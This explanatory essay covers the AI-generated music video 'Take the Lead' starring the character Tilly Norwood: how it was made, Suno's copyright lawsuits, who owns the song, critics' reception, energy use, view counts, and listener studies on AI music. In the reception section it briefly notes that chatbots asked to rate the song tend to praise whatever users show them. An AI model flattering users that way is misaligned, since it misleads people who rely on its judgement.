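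Wan-Animate, which Alibaba published in September 2025, works this way. It can either animate a still picture of the character or put the character into the filmed footage in the actor's place and adjust the lighting to match. Creativepool's *Particle6 London*, a portfolio page that gives the company's side, describes van der Velden performing on screen "with AI post-production layered on top". That sounds more like the second option, but it could describe either.

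With either option, the actor supplies the timing, gestures, mouth shapes and as much of the expression as the software can detect, and the generator adds the skin, hair, teeth, clothes and light. A raised eyebrow will usually carry over, but a slight tightening around the eyes may not. This is much closer to puppetry than "AI Commissioner" was, because the result now includes a person's timing. The singing is an exception, since van der Velden was presumably miming to Suno's voice.

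Performance capture with generative AI is slightly older than Particle6 and TheWrap suggest. The American company Runway released a tool for transferring an actor's facial performance to a generated character in October 2024, and Wan-Animate handled whole bodies the following autumn. Particle6 described the technique as "only available this year", and TheWrap says it became possible with generative AI "in the last few months". The tools had probably only recently become good enough for what van der Velden wanted to do.

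### One shot from idea to final cut

The rooftop scene near the start of the video shows how the parts of the production were combined. Particle6 has published only part of the process, so each step is given with its source.

1. The team decides that Norwood will sing above London with the sun low behind her, and what she will wear. (Particle6 lists a director, a production designer and a costume designer. A costume designer on a production without cloth presumably collects reference pictures and describes the outfit in words.)
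2. Somebody generates the song and picks a version. (Particle6 names Suno. That the song came before the filming is an inference, but a performer needs a fixed track to mime to.)
3. Van der Velden performs the lines on camera. (Particle6 says she acted the part, but not where or in what. In her interview with TheWrap she said actors could do such work in pyjamas.)
4. The prompter makes a still of Norwood in costume on the roof, probably after many failed attempts. (General practice.)
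5. A video generator combines the still, the filmed performance and a written description into a clip of a few seconds. (General practice, and consistent with the company's outline.)
6. The team checks the clip for extra fingers, drifting eyes and a mouth out of time with the words, then changes the instructions and runs it again. (General practice. Van der Velden says only that good AI content "isn't instant".)
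7. The editor cuts the best clip to the music, matches its colours to those of the neighbouring shots and adds any lettering. (Particle6 lists an editor. The rest is general practice.)

Much of this is ordinary film-making, with steps four to six replacing the shoot. One person could have made the song in an afternoon, whereas a conventional production would have employed a composer, musicians and a singer.

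### Why the freckles move

Viewers noticed that Norwood's freckles shift, the newspaper text is gibberish and the banknotes are unreadable. All three faults result from how video generators work.

Norwood's freckles can move because the generator draws her face afresh for each clip and doesn't store the position of any freckle. A freckle on Gollum would stay in place because an artist would have painted it onto a digital head, and the computer would have moved it with the head. Within a clip of Norwood, comparing frames with one another keeps large features such as the nose in place. But a freckle three pixels wide is smaller than one cell of a grid like Wan's, so the program reproduces the general look of freckled skin and puts individual freckles wherever they look plausible. The program doesn't compare frames from different clips.

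Small print fails for the same reason, but the errors are more obvious because a misplaced stroke makes a letter unrecognizable, while a freckle a few pixels out of place still looks like a freckle. The generator has learned how a column of newsprint looks from a distance, and it reproduces that look without forming words. In the still that PetaPixel reproduces under the caption "Garbled text appears in the video", the headline "WHO NEEDS HER?" is clear, either because its letters are large enough to survive the compression or because somebody set it by hand. The banknotes are about the hardest case because their lettering is tiny and they move fast and overlap, though film productions also use fake notes and few viewers read them.

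Norwood's failure to blink is odder, because van der Velden performed the part and would have blinked. Either the software missed her blinks, which last a fraction of a second, or those shots weren't based on a filmed performance.

The tools' limits explain why these faults appeared, but not why the team left them in. An editor can lay a page of real text over a generated newspaper in an hour or so, though freckles are much harder to fix. Perhaps the team ran out of time before the Oscars, or thought nobody would read the newspaper's small text.

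### Suno in court

Suno, the company whose program was used to make the song, is in legal trouble over how it obtained its training music. In June 2024 the three biggest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued it in Boston for copying their recordings. Warner settled in November 2025 and became a partner. Under that deal, Suno was to release licensed models in 2026 and drop the existing ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Universal and Sony continued their lawsuit.

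Suno admits most of the facts but denies that it acted unlawfully. In court papers quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, it concedes that building the service took "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably included" the record companies' own. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno also admits taking audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program that saves streams as files. Suno's main defence is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new that doesn't take the original's place in the market. The Boston court has not yet ruled on this defence.

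The YouTube downloads could decide the case. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains this by citing a lawsuit that authors brought against the AI company Anthropic. The judge in that case accepted that training on books was fair use, but only if the company had obtained its copies legitimately. Anthropic had used pirated copies, and it settled for $1.5 billion. In August 2026 Judge Dennis Saylor let Universal and Sony add a claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading.

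The same judge refused to let the companies expand the case from 560 recordings to more than 60,000. American law allows up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so the expansion would have raised the possible damages from $84 million to over $9 billion. The companies instead filed a second suit in September over 60,202 more recordings. Suno has asked the court to pause that suit until the first case settles the fair use question. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could settle it, so a ruling before the second half of 2027 looks unlikely.

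In Germany, the Munich Regional Court moved faster, ruling against Suno on 31 July 2026 in a case about six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court found Suno's model had memorised the songs and would reproduce them in response to fairly simple prompts. The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs, disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages. The judgment is not yet enforceable, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

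Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court held the system's provider liable, not the user, which may be the important part of that ruling for a customer such as Particle6. The suits in Boston and Munich also target the provider, Suno, and neither depends on whether "Take the Lead" resembles anybody's song.

More plaintiffs sued Suno throughout the autumn. The publisher Round Hill is seeking damages that it says could reach a billion dollars, and collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have their own cases. In November, the owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued, Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

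The country singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have brought claims against Suno over their names and voices rather than their recordings. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) describes their allegation that typing in the salsa bandleader Willie Colón's name produced trombone-led salsa with that name in the lyrics. Suno replies that its current models turn artists' names into general musical descriptions. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in late November in light of a new complaint the musicians had filed the day before, so the ruling was less of a victory than the headline suggests.

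Suno released its licensed models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed Warner music and data from its users. But Universal and Sony argue that Suno found an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

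Suno's v6 came six months too late for "Take the Lead", which Particle6 made with one of the older models. Parts of the music business were already refusing to handle songs from those models. According to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, the distributor Believe blocked songs from Suno's then-current models in April 2026, a month after the song's release, and later accepted only songs from the new ones.

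### Who owns "Take the Lead"?

Suno tells paying subscribers that they own what they generate. But under its terms of service in force since September, it transfers only whatever rights it has and doesn't promise "that any copyright will vest in any Output". In the United States, there may be no copyright to transfer.

American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its creator. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office had published its view that prompts alone do not give the user enough control to count as authorship, however many times the user rewrites them. Human work that remains recognisable in the result keeps its protection. The lyrics of "Take the Lead" are probably protected if a person wrote them, but probably not if a chatbot did, as ChatGPT did for the script of "AI Commissioner".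 The melody, the arrangement and the singing have little claim to protection. The video has a stronger claim, because people chose and ordered the shots and van der Velden's acting is visible in some of them.

Copyright is easier to claim in Britain, where section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows fifty years of protection for a work that a computer generates without a human author. The law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. That would most naturally be Particle6, though it could arguably be Suno. Courts have rarely applied the rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a song be original, because judges normally define originality by a human author's choices. In late 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule. British law also protects a sound recording separately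 from the song, without requiring the same kind of originality, so Particle6 probably owns at least the recording.

Someone who copied the tune would therefore face less legal risk in the United States than in the United Kingdom. The song tells American actors that AI is "a chance to own what we impart", but an actor who made a song the same way might find that anyone in the United States was free to copy most of it.

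### "Only licensed material"

The statement in The Ankler that van der Velden works "only with licensed material" was already doubtful in November 2025, and the use of Suno four months later makes it more doubtful. Suno had no licensed models at the time, and the company has admitted taking training audio from YouTube. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* also mentions a 2026 leak showing that Suno had scraped decades' worth of music and podcasts from YouTube, Deezer and other platforms for its earlier models.

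The sentence is the interviewer's, not van der Velden's, and it predates the song. She had said only that she hoped the court cases over training data would be settled. When she used Suno, it had settled with Warner but not with Universal or Sony.

Nobody outside the company can check the video tools either, because Particle6 hasn't named them. For the song, Particle6 could easily have avoided the problem by paying a songwriter and a singer. Van der Velden, who trained in musical theatre, could have sung it herself.

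## How critics and viewers received it

Within days of the release, Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch and Mouriquand of Euronews called "Take the Lead" the worst song they had ever come across, and Tangermann of Futurism called it the worst music video. Mouriquand assured readers that they would agree. Creative Bloq's *My final goodbye to AI ragebait* quoted Silberling's verdict.

Few of these critics review music professionally. Most write about technology or entertainment news, and some had already taken a position on the character. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar had argued in 2025 that no amount of casting could make Norwood human, and he began his review by recalling that argument. The reviews therefore partly continue the previous autumn's debate and are not judgments of the video alone. They also contain specific complaints, some much better founded than others.

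### A bland song and a careless video

The critics' specific complaints suggest a mediocre song more than the worst one anyone has ever heard. The New World's *AI actress Tilly is pointless and silly* called the song instantly forgettable, Merkel found it repetitive, boring and flat, and Mouriquand compared Norwood's stage presence to unseasoned tofu.

In Creative Bloq, Natalie Fear calls the song a generic power ballad but says it "has all the makings of a moving song", with emotive chord changes and a choir behind the voice. She complains that it borrows the devices that usually move people, yet leaves her cold. Plenty of power ballads by human singers do the same. Fear also knew the singer was an AI before she pressed play, so it is hard to say how much of her reaction is due to the recording itself.

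Several reviewers disliked the voice. Ulanoff thought it sounded auto-tuned, like a human voice altered by pitch-correction software, and Tangermann called it highly processed and uncanny. Producers regularly give human singers that sound, often on purpose, so on its own it is a weak criticism of AI.

Ulanoff also asked two chatbots, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, to rate the song, and both were more favorable than he was. Gemini called it "technically flawless" and gave it four stars as a tech demo and three as a pop song. These ratings are very weak evidence of quality, because chatbots tend to praise whatever a user shows them and Ulanoff doesn't say whether either one processed the recording or only text about it. ChatGPT said the song resembles a polished Spotify track because AI models train on thousands of them. Critics who called the song generic were making much the same observation,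 though they meant it as a criticism.

The complaints about the visuals are stronger because anyone can check them. Film Stories noticed that Norwood's looks change subtly between shots. Merkel found the whole video too shiny and spotted the Chinese Theatre in Los Angeles with "CHNESSE" on its sign. The shot lasts about a second, and Merkel objects that the team evidently thought that was too short to matter. He asks what the video looked like before the editors got to it. This is a criticism of workmanship, so it would stand even for someone with no objection to AI, and it matters because the video is a showpiece for a company selling its taste and judgement.

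Merkel does grant that the walking and jumping look basically natural, that the locations are recognisable and that the video tells a coherent story. The Express Tribune's *AI star shines, but humans remain irreplaceable* (2026) was also milder than most, calling the video "visually striking but imperfect in execution", which seems about right. Merkel then says that a technology meant to replace film crews should at least match a film from 1995, presumably *Toy Story*. This is a harsh standard for a four-minute pop video made by eighteen people, since Pixar spent years on *Toy Story* with a far larger team. But Particle6 had invited such comparisons by talking about Scarlett Johansson.

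Film Stories asked why the video wasn't filmed for real if it still needed eighteen people. Tangermann likewise wondered what the same eighteen might have made without AI. They could have filmed a woman singing on a roof, but a packed stadium, a private airliner and a flight through the clouds on a flamingo would have cost far more, so AI makes most sense for those scenes. The opening card gives the number of people but not their hours or the budget, so viewers can't tell whether using AI saved time or money.

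### Relief for actors

Some of the harshest reviewers found the video reassuring. Ulanoff was "heartened" that it was so bad. McNamara called it an unexpected gift to actors, who could worry a little less because AI could not yet lip-sync properly, let alone act. Mouriquand thought real performers had nothing to fear, and The New World said the same of musicians.

McNamara expected the company's attempt at persuasion to backfire, and compared van der Velden to the actor Timothée Chalamet, whose public suggestion that opera and ballet had no devoted fans showed how many they have. The trade site C21Media also thought the attempt had backfired, based on the derision on YouTube.

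The reviews don't justify the relief. A bad video from one small London company shows what that company could do in early 2026 with the tools it chose. It is weak evidence of what better-funded teams could do, and weaker evidence of what the following year's tools could do. Ulanoff seems to have known this, because his headline ends with "for now". The reviews also offer little reassurance to background actors, who had more to fear than stars, because their work doesn't require singing, holding a close-up or star quality.

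Merkel saw the danger more clearly, writing that AI "never has to be good, it just has to be good enough". Producers do buy a lot of adequate work, and even a video that is dreadful as a star vehicle can show that the same tools are good enough for a ten-second advertisement. Merkel also suspected that studios were working harder to lower audiences' expectations than to improve the product, but he offered no evidence for this.

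McNamara also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the quality of the video. She says audiences care about actors partly because actors are people who age, trip over, fall ill, say stupid things and shop at supermarkets. A more convincing Tilly Norwood would still have no life outside the screen to be curious about. This explains well why people follow film stars, but it is a weaker defence of the thousands of working actors whose private lives the public knows nothing about.

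### The lecture, the Oscars and the word "human"

Many reviewers cared less about how the song sounded than about being told what to think. Popverse objected that the company was trying to shame actors into accepting a technology meant to replace them, less than three years after they had gone on strike partly over AI. Mouriquand described the song as petulant, then as propaganda. Fear found the lines about falling behind and scaling up eerie, and said a cynic could see them as manipulation.

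"Propaganda" is a bit strong, and the video is closer to an advertisement, since it carries the company's name and expresses an opinion that its chief executive had already published as an essay. The complaint about tone is fair, however, because actors had asked for consent and payment and got career advice instead.

Mouriquand and Tangermann both accused the company of misjudging the mood by releasing the video during Oscar week. The timing was certainly rude, but this is the weakest of the critics' objections, because waiting until April would not have made the song's argument any better or worse.

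Reviewers also disliked hearing an AI character claim to be human, though the line makes some sense if van der Velden is singing it. Fear thought the claim showed the basic problem with AI actors. She argued that Norwood wants the credit due to a human being, or at least to eighteen of them, while the lyrics present AI as a better tool than human craft. Merkel advised his readers to picture a toaster with a smiley face drawn on it, so that they wouldn't feel they were watching somebody insult a young woman. His serious concern was that AI companies increasingly hint that their products are sentient. Those hints deserve criticism, but this video, with its opening card and failed CAPTCHA, is a poor example of them.

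### A reviewer who laughed

The clearest exception to the hostility came from Germany. *Tilly Norwood's first song*, published in the technology news site heise online's column for internet oddities, called the video "astonishingly quirky, funny, and clever". The reviewer grinned at Norwood struggling to click on all the pictures of bicycles, enjoyed hearing her sing about scaling while she walked between racks of servers, and compared the lyrics to Britney Spears's ballad "I'm Not a Girl, Not Yet a Woman". The only part the reviewer didn't find funny was the joke about unharmed flamingos.

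This review differs from the others mostly in how the reviewer interpreted the video. Whether viewers laugh or wince at the syrupy sunset over London depends on whether they think the kitsch is deliberate or sincere. The reviewer was right to point out the server-room scene, because it gives the start-up jargon in the chorus a visual punchline.

But the review gives the company too much credit. It calls the artificial look "absolutely intentional" and includes the moments when Norwood's face slips among the absurd touches. Those slips are more likely accidental, since video generators produce them unprompted.

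The review ends by accepting the unions' main point, that AI models, and therefore Tilly Norwood, wouldn't exist without human work. It then says that making a music video is a smarter way to engage with the subject than wanting to ban everything. That may be true, but making one doesn't pay the people whose work trained the models.

### Water, electricity and memory chips

Kevin E G Perry of The Independent objected to the water and energy that AI uses. He extrapolated from a 2023 estimate for ChatGPT and didn't measure this video's use. The estimate doesn't apply well to video because ChatGPT writes text, and a few seconds of generated video can take hundreds of times as much electricity as a written answer. Water use depends on how and where a data centre cools its machines, and Particle6 hasn't named its video tools or the data centres that run them.

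By a rough estimate, generating "Take the Lead" may have used nearly 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about what a typical British home uses in two months. The estimate relies on measurements MIT Technology Review published in 2025, in which an openly available video model used a little under one kilowatt-hour for a five-second clip. The music video is as long as about fifty such clips, and the estimate assumes ten attempts at each, which is a guess. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, and the estimate excludes the electricity used to train the models.

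That isn't much for a music video. One passenger's return flight from London to Los Angeles would probably do more harm to the climate. Van der Velden had claimed in Lisbon that AI could cut a production's carbon footprint, and on these numbers she may well be right about videos that would otherwise need travel and large sets.

Viewers who raised the subject were objecting to the whole industry's consumption, and to using any resources on something they hadn't asked for, rather than estimating what this video used. Anyone who sees a video as "slop", a term of abuse for AI-generated material that people find shoddy, careless or unwanted, will think that even a small amount of electricity was too much. One YouTube commenter quoted by The New World complained that "nerd CEOs" expected people to want slop "instead of a healthy water supply". Another, quoted by Film Stories, would have preferred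 cheaper RAM, the memory chips in computers and phones, which had become much more expensive as manufacturers turned to supplying AI data centres.

### How many people watched

Several writers noted the video's view count when they published. The later counts come from less established sites, including AI Musicpreneur (2026), which don't give an exact time for them.

| Time after release | Views on YouTube | Comments | Source |
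|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | Just over 4,000 | About 80 | Gizmodo |
| Not given, probably the first day | 22,544 | Not given | Film Stories |
| 24 hours | 69,000 | More than 1,000 | Broadcast |
| Not given | About 98,000 | Not given | AI Musicpreneur |
| Not given, spring 2026 | 237,000 | Not given | Merkel |

The video gained about 1,000 views an hour at first and more than 3,000 an hour over the rest of the first day. Press coverage may explain the increase, although Gizmodo pointed out that Deadline, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter had all run stories by the time the video had 4,000 views. Viewing then slowed, and nearly 30% of the views in Merkel's total came in the first 24 hours.

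Merkel wrote that "only" 237,000 people had watched the video, but that figure counts views, and one person can account for several. It is a poor result for a character that had been in newspapers all over the world, though it would be a very good one for an unknown singer's first single. It suggests that far more people read about the video than watched it.

The video's view count doesn't measure how many people liked it. Film Stories suspected that rage and hate-watching had inflated even the early count, and the viewers must also have included journalists, worried actors and people whose friends had sent them the link. YouTube has hidden dislike counts from the public since 2021, so outsiders can't directly compare approval with disapproval.

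Broadcast found the YouTube comments "almost universally critical" of the song, the lyrics, the visuals and AI-generated content in general. One commenter said the song made Rebecca Black's "Friday", a 2011 single famous for being bad, look like a masterpiece. Few viewers commented, with roughly one comment for every 69 views after 24 hours, and those who did may not be typical. Bored viewers usually close the tab, while people who are furious or have thought of a good joke are more likely to write, and their jokes attract more jokes. Still, a much-loved video would have drawn some defenders.

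Subscriber numbers are a slightly better guide to whether people like Norwood, because people seldom subscribe to a channel whose videos they hate. Norwood's YouTube channel had 3,730 subscribers when Film Stories checked. Gizmodo found only three followers on TikTok, but the page was nearly empty, so this mainly shows that the company wasn't using it. On Instagram the character had nearly 90,000 followers, up from 50,000 in early October. Gizmodo concluded that Norwood was good at attracting press but not very popular, which the numbers support everywhere except Instagram.

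### Why Instagram was kinder

Broadcast reported that most of the comments on Norwood's Instagram page praised both the song and the creation of the character, which almost no one else mentioned. The reaction there was nearly the opposite of the reaction to the video elsewhere on the same day.

The most likely reason is that different people were commenting. Norwood's Instagram followers had chosen to see her posts, and many people who hate the idea of an AI actress would never have followed her or would have unfollowed her by March. The YouTube page was open to everyone, and TechRadar, Futurism and heise online all embedded that version of the video, so many viewers watched it right after reading that it was awful.

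The two sites also encourage different kinds of comments. Under a YouTube video, people tend to write reviews. On Instagram, the account speaks as Tilly, and Gizmodo mentions clips in which the character talks to her "fans". Commenting there is a bit like writing to a soap opera character, and people who do that are usually willing to play along.

The friendly Instagram comments may have less flattering explanations. Particle6 may have deleted critical comments or filtered out certain words, though it could have done the same on YouTube, where it left up a thousand mocking comments. Some of the compliments may also have come from automated accounts, which post them under pictures of attractive young women and would do so just as readily for an AI-generated one. Broadcast gives no numbers for the friendly comments and didn't look into who wrote them.

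So Norwood probably did have some real admirers despite the poor reviews, though it's unclear how many. Pleasant comments from self-selected followers can't show whether a wider audience would accept the character in a film, and neither can the jeering on YouTube.

### Was the outrage the point?

Particle6 answered the reviews by saying it had been running an experiment. Van der Velden described Norwood as a way to test the creative limits of AI, and her spokeswoman, Michelle Waldron, told TheWrap that the video was "part of the bigger experimentation", as Netflix Junkie's *AI Actor Tilly Norwood Is Back With a Music Video* reports. On that view, the size of the audience hardly matters, because a company that sells AI production can learn a lot from making an unpopular song.

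This is reasonable but incomplete, because the company had also set out to win actors over. It would surely have counted a warm response from them as a success.

Fear suspected a different motive. She called the video "pure, unrefined ragebait", meaning material that spreads because it makes people angry. She argued that outrage brings attention, which rewards the company and gives it a reason to make more. She said that by writing her article, which embeds one of Norwood's Instagram posts, she was fanning the flames too. Her solution was to stop complaining about AI slop and write about creative uses of the technology that she thought worthwhile, such as the AI-generated worlds of the artist Niceaunties.

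Gizmodo also listed itself "regretfully" among the publications that had given the video headlines. These writers had a sensible reason to cover the story, since actors and unions were taking the character seriously. Their coverage gave a small company a week of international publicity that it could not have afforded to buy.

Whether Particle6 planned it that way is less clear, and Fear leaves the question open. It seems unlikely that the company made the video bad on purpose. *Who killed Tilly Norwood?*, an article in the AI video newsletter Generated Weekly, describes the character as a proof of concept and a marketing tool, meant to convince sceptics in film and advertising that this kind of production is viable. Such clients may not care how many teenagers like the song, but they would notice a misspelt sign. If Particle6 wanted their business, it had every reason to make the video look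 as good as it could.

Particle6 probably expected anger and didn't mind. It had seen the row that followed Zurich, and it released a song about it, addressed to the people who had been angriest. It later more or less said so on the character's website, where it has Norwood remark that people have been talking about her, not always kindly, and that getting them to talk about AI "was the entire point". Like the rest of the "awareness project" explanation, this came afterwards, so it doesn't prove what anyone intended in March.

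Fear's remedy has a drawback, too. If critics had ignored the video, Particle6 would have lost some publicity, but no critic would have answered the video's advice to actors in the week it was released. The attention didn't obviously win Norwood fans, at least on YouTube. By September 2026, Particle6 was also selling to people who disliked her. Her website offered an "Anti-Tilly" T-shirt for £15 and a matching mug for £22.50, the same prices as the versions for her admirers.

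## Whether audiences reject AI music for being AI or for being bad

Everyone who reviewed "Take the Lead" knew that an AI character was singing it, so their contempt has two possible explanations. The song and video may be bad enough that people would have disliked them whoever made them. Or people may have disliked them mainly because AI made them, in which case a much better song might have done little better. The difference matters to Particle6 because better software would fix only the first problem. It also matters to actors, because an objection to AI itself would protect their jobs for longer than technical flaws such as bad lip-syncing.

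In November 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer came close to running a blind test of AI music. Its editors gave their pop critic the audio of "Betrayed by this Town", a song by an AI singer called Anna Indiana, without saying who had made it. In *My editors made me review the Anna Indiana song*, he called it "catchy enough" but "mechanical", and listed an AI bot among its possible makers. He wrote "Eww" after he learned that the singer was AI and watched the video.

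The editors told him the singer was an AI at the same time as they first showed him her face, so what looks like a reaction to the news may partly be a reaction to the face. He disliked the face most, and wrote that with only the sound, a listener can still imagine a real person singing. He had already made his main complaints about the song before anyone told him the singer was an AI.

### An experiment that separates the two

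Researchers can test whether the AI label itself puts listeners off by mislabeling some songs. They take songs made by people and songs made by AI, and play every song to many listeners, telling some that a person made it and others that AI did. They assign the labels at random, so people who hate AI end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If a song gets lower ratings with the AI label, the label is the likely cause, because the sound is the same.

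Suppose the average ratings out of ten came out like this. The numbers are invented.

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Songs made by people | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Songs made by AI | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The label effect is the change in ratings that comes from telling people AI made a work. Averaging each column gives 6.7 for songs labelled "human" and 5.7 for songs labelled "AI", so the AI label lowers the average rating by one point. Averaging each row gives 6.6 for songs made by humans and 5.8 for songs made by AI, a quality difference of 0.8. "Quality" here only means how much these listeners liked the songs.

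Outside the laboratory, people mostly compare human songs they know to be human with AI songs they know to be AI. In this example, that comparison is 7.0 against 5.2, a gap of 1.8. The gap is the sum of the label effect and the quality difference, but nobody could separate them using those two numbers alone. The reviews of "Take the Lead" are even less informative because they supply only the bottom right-hand cell.

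In the table, the AI label lowers the human songs' scores by 0.8 points and the AI songs' scores by 1.2. The drop may be larger for the AI songs because listeners who are told a song is AI start noticing faults that really are there.

Many researchers use a simpler version, playing the same recordings under two labels without comparing human and AI songs. This measures the label's effect but can't show whether AI music is worse.

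### How much the label costs

In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played one-minute piano clips to 300 American adults. Some were versions of pieces by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketèlbey, and the others were counterparts in the same key and tempo, made with the composing program AIVA. While each clip played, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". Afterwards, listeners said whether they had imagined a story and how engaging it was.

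Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the clips labeled as human-made and 50% of those labeled as AI-made. Their engagement, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 3.42 for the human label and 3.23 for the AI label. This gap of 0.19 points is probably real but small. The standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, was about six times as large. Who had really composed the music made no detectable difference. Ratings of how enjoyable and moving the music was followed a similar pattern.

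The gap was somewhat larger in a simpler experiment by Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*. They played 178 people instrumental tracks drawn from 76 they had made with Suno and a rival program, Stable Audio. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the music averaged 3.18 when described as film soundtracks and 2.88 when described as AI. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because "film soundtrack" suggests a composer who is both human and good enough to be hired for a film.

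A third group had to guess whether a person or AI had composed each track. Its average rating was 2.87, almost the same as in the group that knew. Suspecting that a track was made by AI may therefore lower its rating as much as being told so.

When Stammer and colleagues accounted for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the drop in scores from the AI label shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The choice of program made a much larger difference in this experiment, with Suno's tracks scoring 0.59 higher than Stable Audio's.

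Neither experiment included singing. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) used songs with vocals and told 400 British and American listeners that either a Norwegian musician or an AI model had created and performed them. People had actually written and sung all the songs, and the researchers had altered the voices with AI. Listeners who thought they were hearing an AI liked the songs about 4 points less out of 100, a difference that again was not statistically significant.

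Before each song, these listeners also read a short description of its maker. Some descriptions were damning, such as one of a folk-pop singer who had bullied and threatened young artists. A damning description lowered liking by about 8 points when the maker was human and about 6 when it was an AI. Listeners seemed to care more about what the maker had done than whether it was human. This is relevant to Norwood because of SAG-AFTRA's complaint about unpaid performers.

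The experiment closest to "Take the Lead" in sound found that listeners did not penalize songs they believed were made by AI. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Suqi Chia and colleagues in Singapore made eight pop songs with Suno and played thirty seconds of each chorus to 64 students. They credited some songs to human-sounding names such as Victoria Moore and others to AI-sounding ones such as TuneSoft. The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when they believed that AI had made the song, and most of their other ratings did not differ. With so few listeners, the researchers could easily have missed a small penalty, though they would probably have detected a large one. The students, who were about 20 years old, may also be unusually relaxed about AI.

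*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners and also found mixed results. The AI label hurts classical music more clearly than electronic music, and it affects considered judgements, such as those of quality and authenticity, more consistently than immediate emotions. One of the reviewed experiments is more relevant to an AI actress because it tested performing rather than composing. Its 120 participants saw and heard classical piano performances, and they liked identical audio less when they believed an AI had played it.

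The three penalties that can be quantified are about 4%, 7.5% and 4% of the scale each team used. A penalty of that size might lower a song's rating from seven out of ten to six and a half, but it couldn't by itself make a good song the worst someone has ever heard.

### Whether the music is any worse

Blind tests suggest that ordinary listeners don't find AI songs much worse than human ones, and sometimes prefer them. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a test in which people compared pairs of songs without knowing their origin. It gives the results as Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. Human songs scored 1,033 and Suno's scored 1,014, so a Suno song would win about 47 times in 100 against a human one. Songs from two other music generators, Udio and Riffusion, beat the human songs.

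Suno did even better in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), where listeners preferred its music by a wide margin to MTG-Jamendo, a research collection drawn from a website for independent musicians. This is a fair comparison with music in general, but an easy one for a company that wants to make a star, because a star's songs compete with the best songs of the year.

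In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) tested how listeners respond to AI pop and electronic dance music, and whether being told that it is AI changes their response. Listeners were more inclined to replay the AI songs than the human ones. Telling them that AI had made a song made them less inclined to replay it and reduced the amount they would pay to hear it, mainly among pop listeners. The paper's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the result but not its size. The result is also in some tension with the Singapore result, since both experiments used pop.

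Listeners are often poor at recognising AI music, too. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Respondents heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% failed to tell them apart. The figure is suspiciously high, because people who guessed should have been right more than 3% of the time. Perhaps the songs were misleading, or the survey counted "don't know" as a failure.

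Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoes of Humanity* that people are better at telling an AI song from a human one when the two songs are similar, and that they often rely on the voice and on technical flaws. Reviewers of "Take the Lead" complained about both, but they already knew the song was AI music.

### Liking a song and admitting it

The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports research by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe in which 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. After listening for a minute, people rated the same AI-generated song as highly when they thought it was AI as when they thought it was human. But even those who enjoyed it were 15 to 25% less willing to endorse it, for instance by replaying or sharing it. Poe said they like the music but don't want to be seen liking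 it.

This may help explain the reception of "Take the Lead", because reviews are public. A journalist who enjoyed the chorus would have had to say so under their own name, in a week when colleagues were calling the song the worst ever. But most reviewers gave reasons for their criticism, and some of the reasons were good, so it doesn't follow that they privately liked the song.

The result is also a reason to be cautious about opinion surveys. In a survey of Americans by TheWrap and the National Research Group, which studies entertainment audiences, 56% said AI actors would never be as good as human ones and 7% said they already were. TheWrap's report gives no sample size. Respondents were predicting the future of a technology rather than judging a scene they had watched. The survey also asked how the use of AI would affect people's interest in various kinds of entertainment. For every kind,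 the biggest group said it would make no difference, though albums and podcasts drew the least favorable answers.

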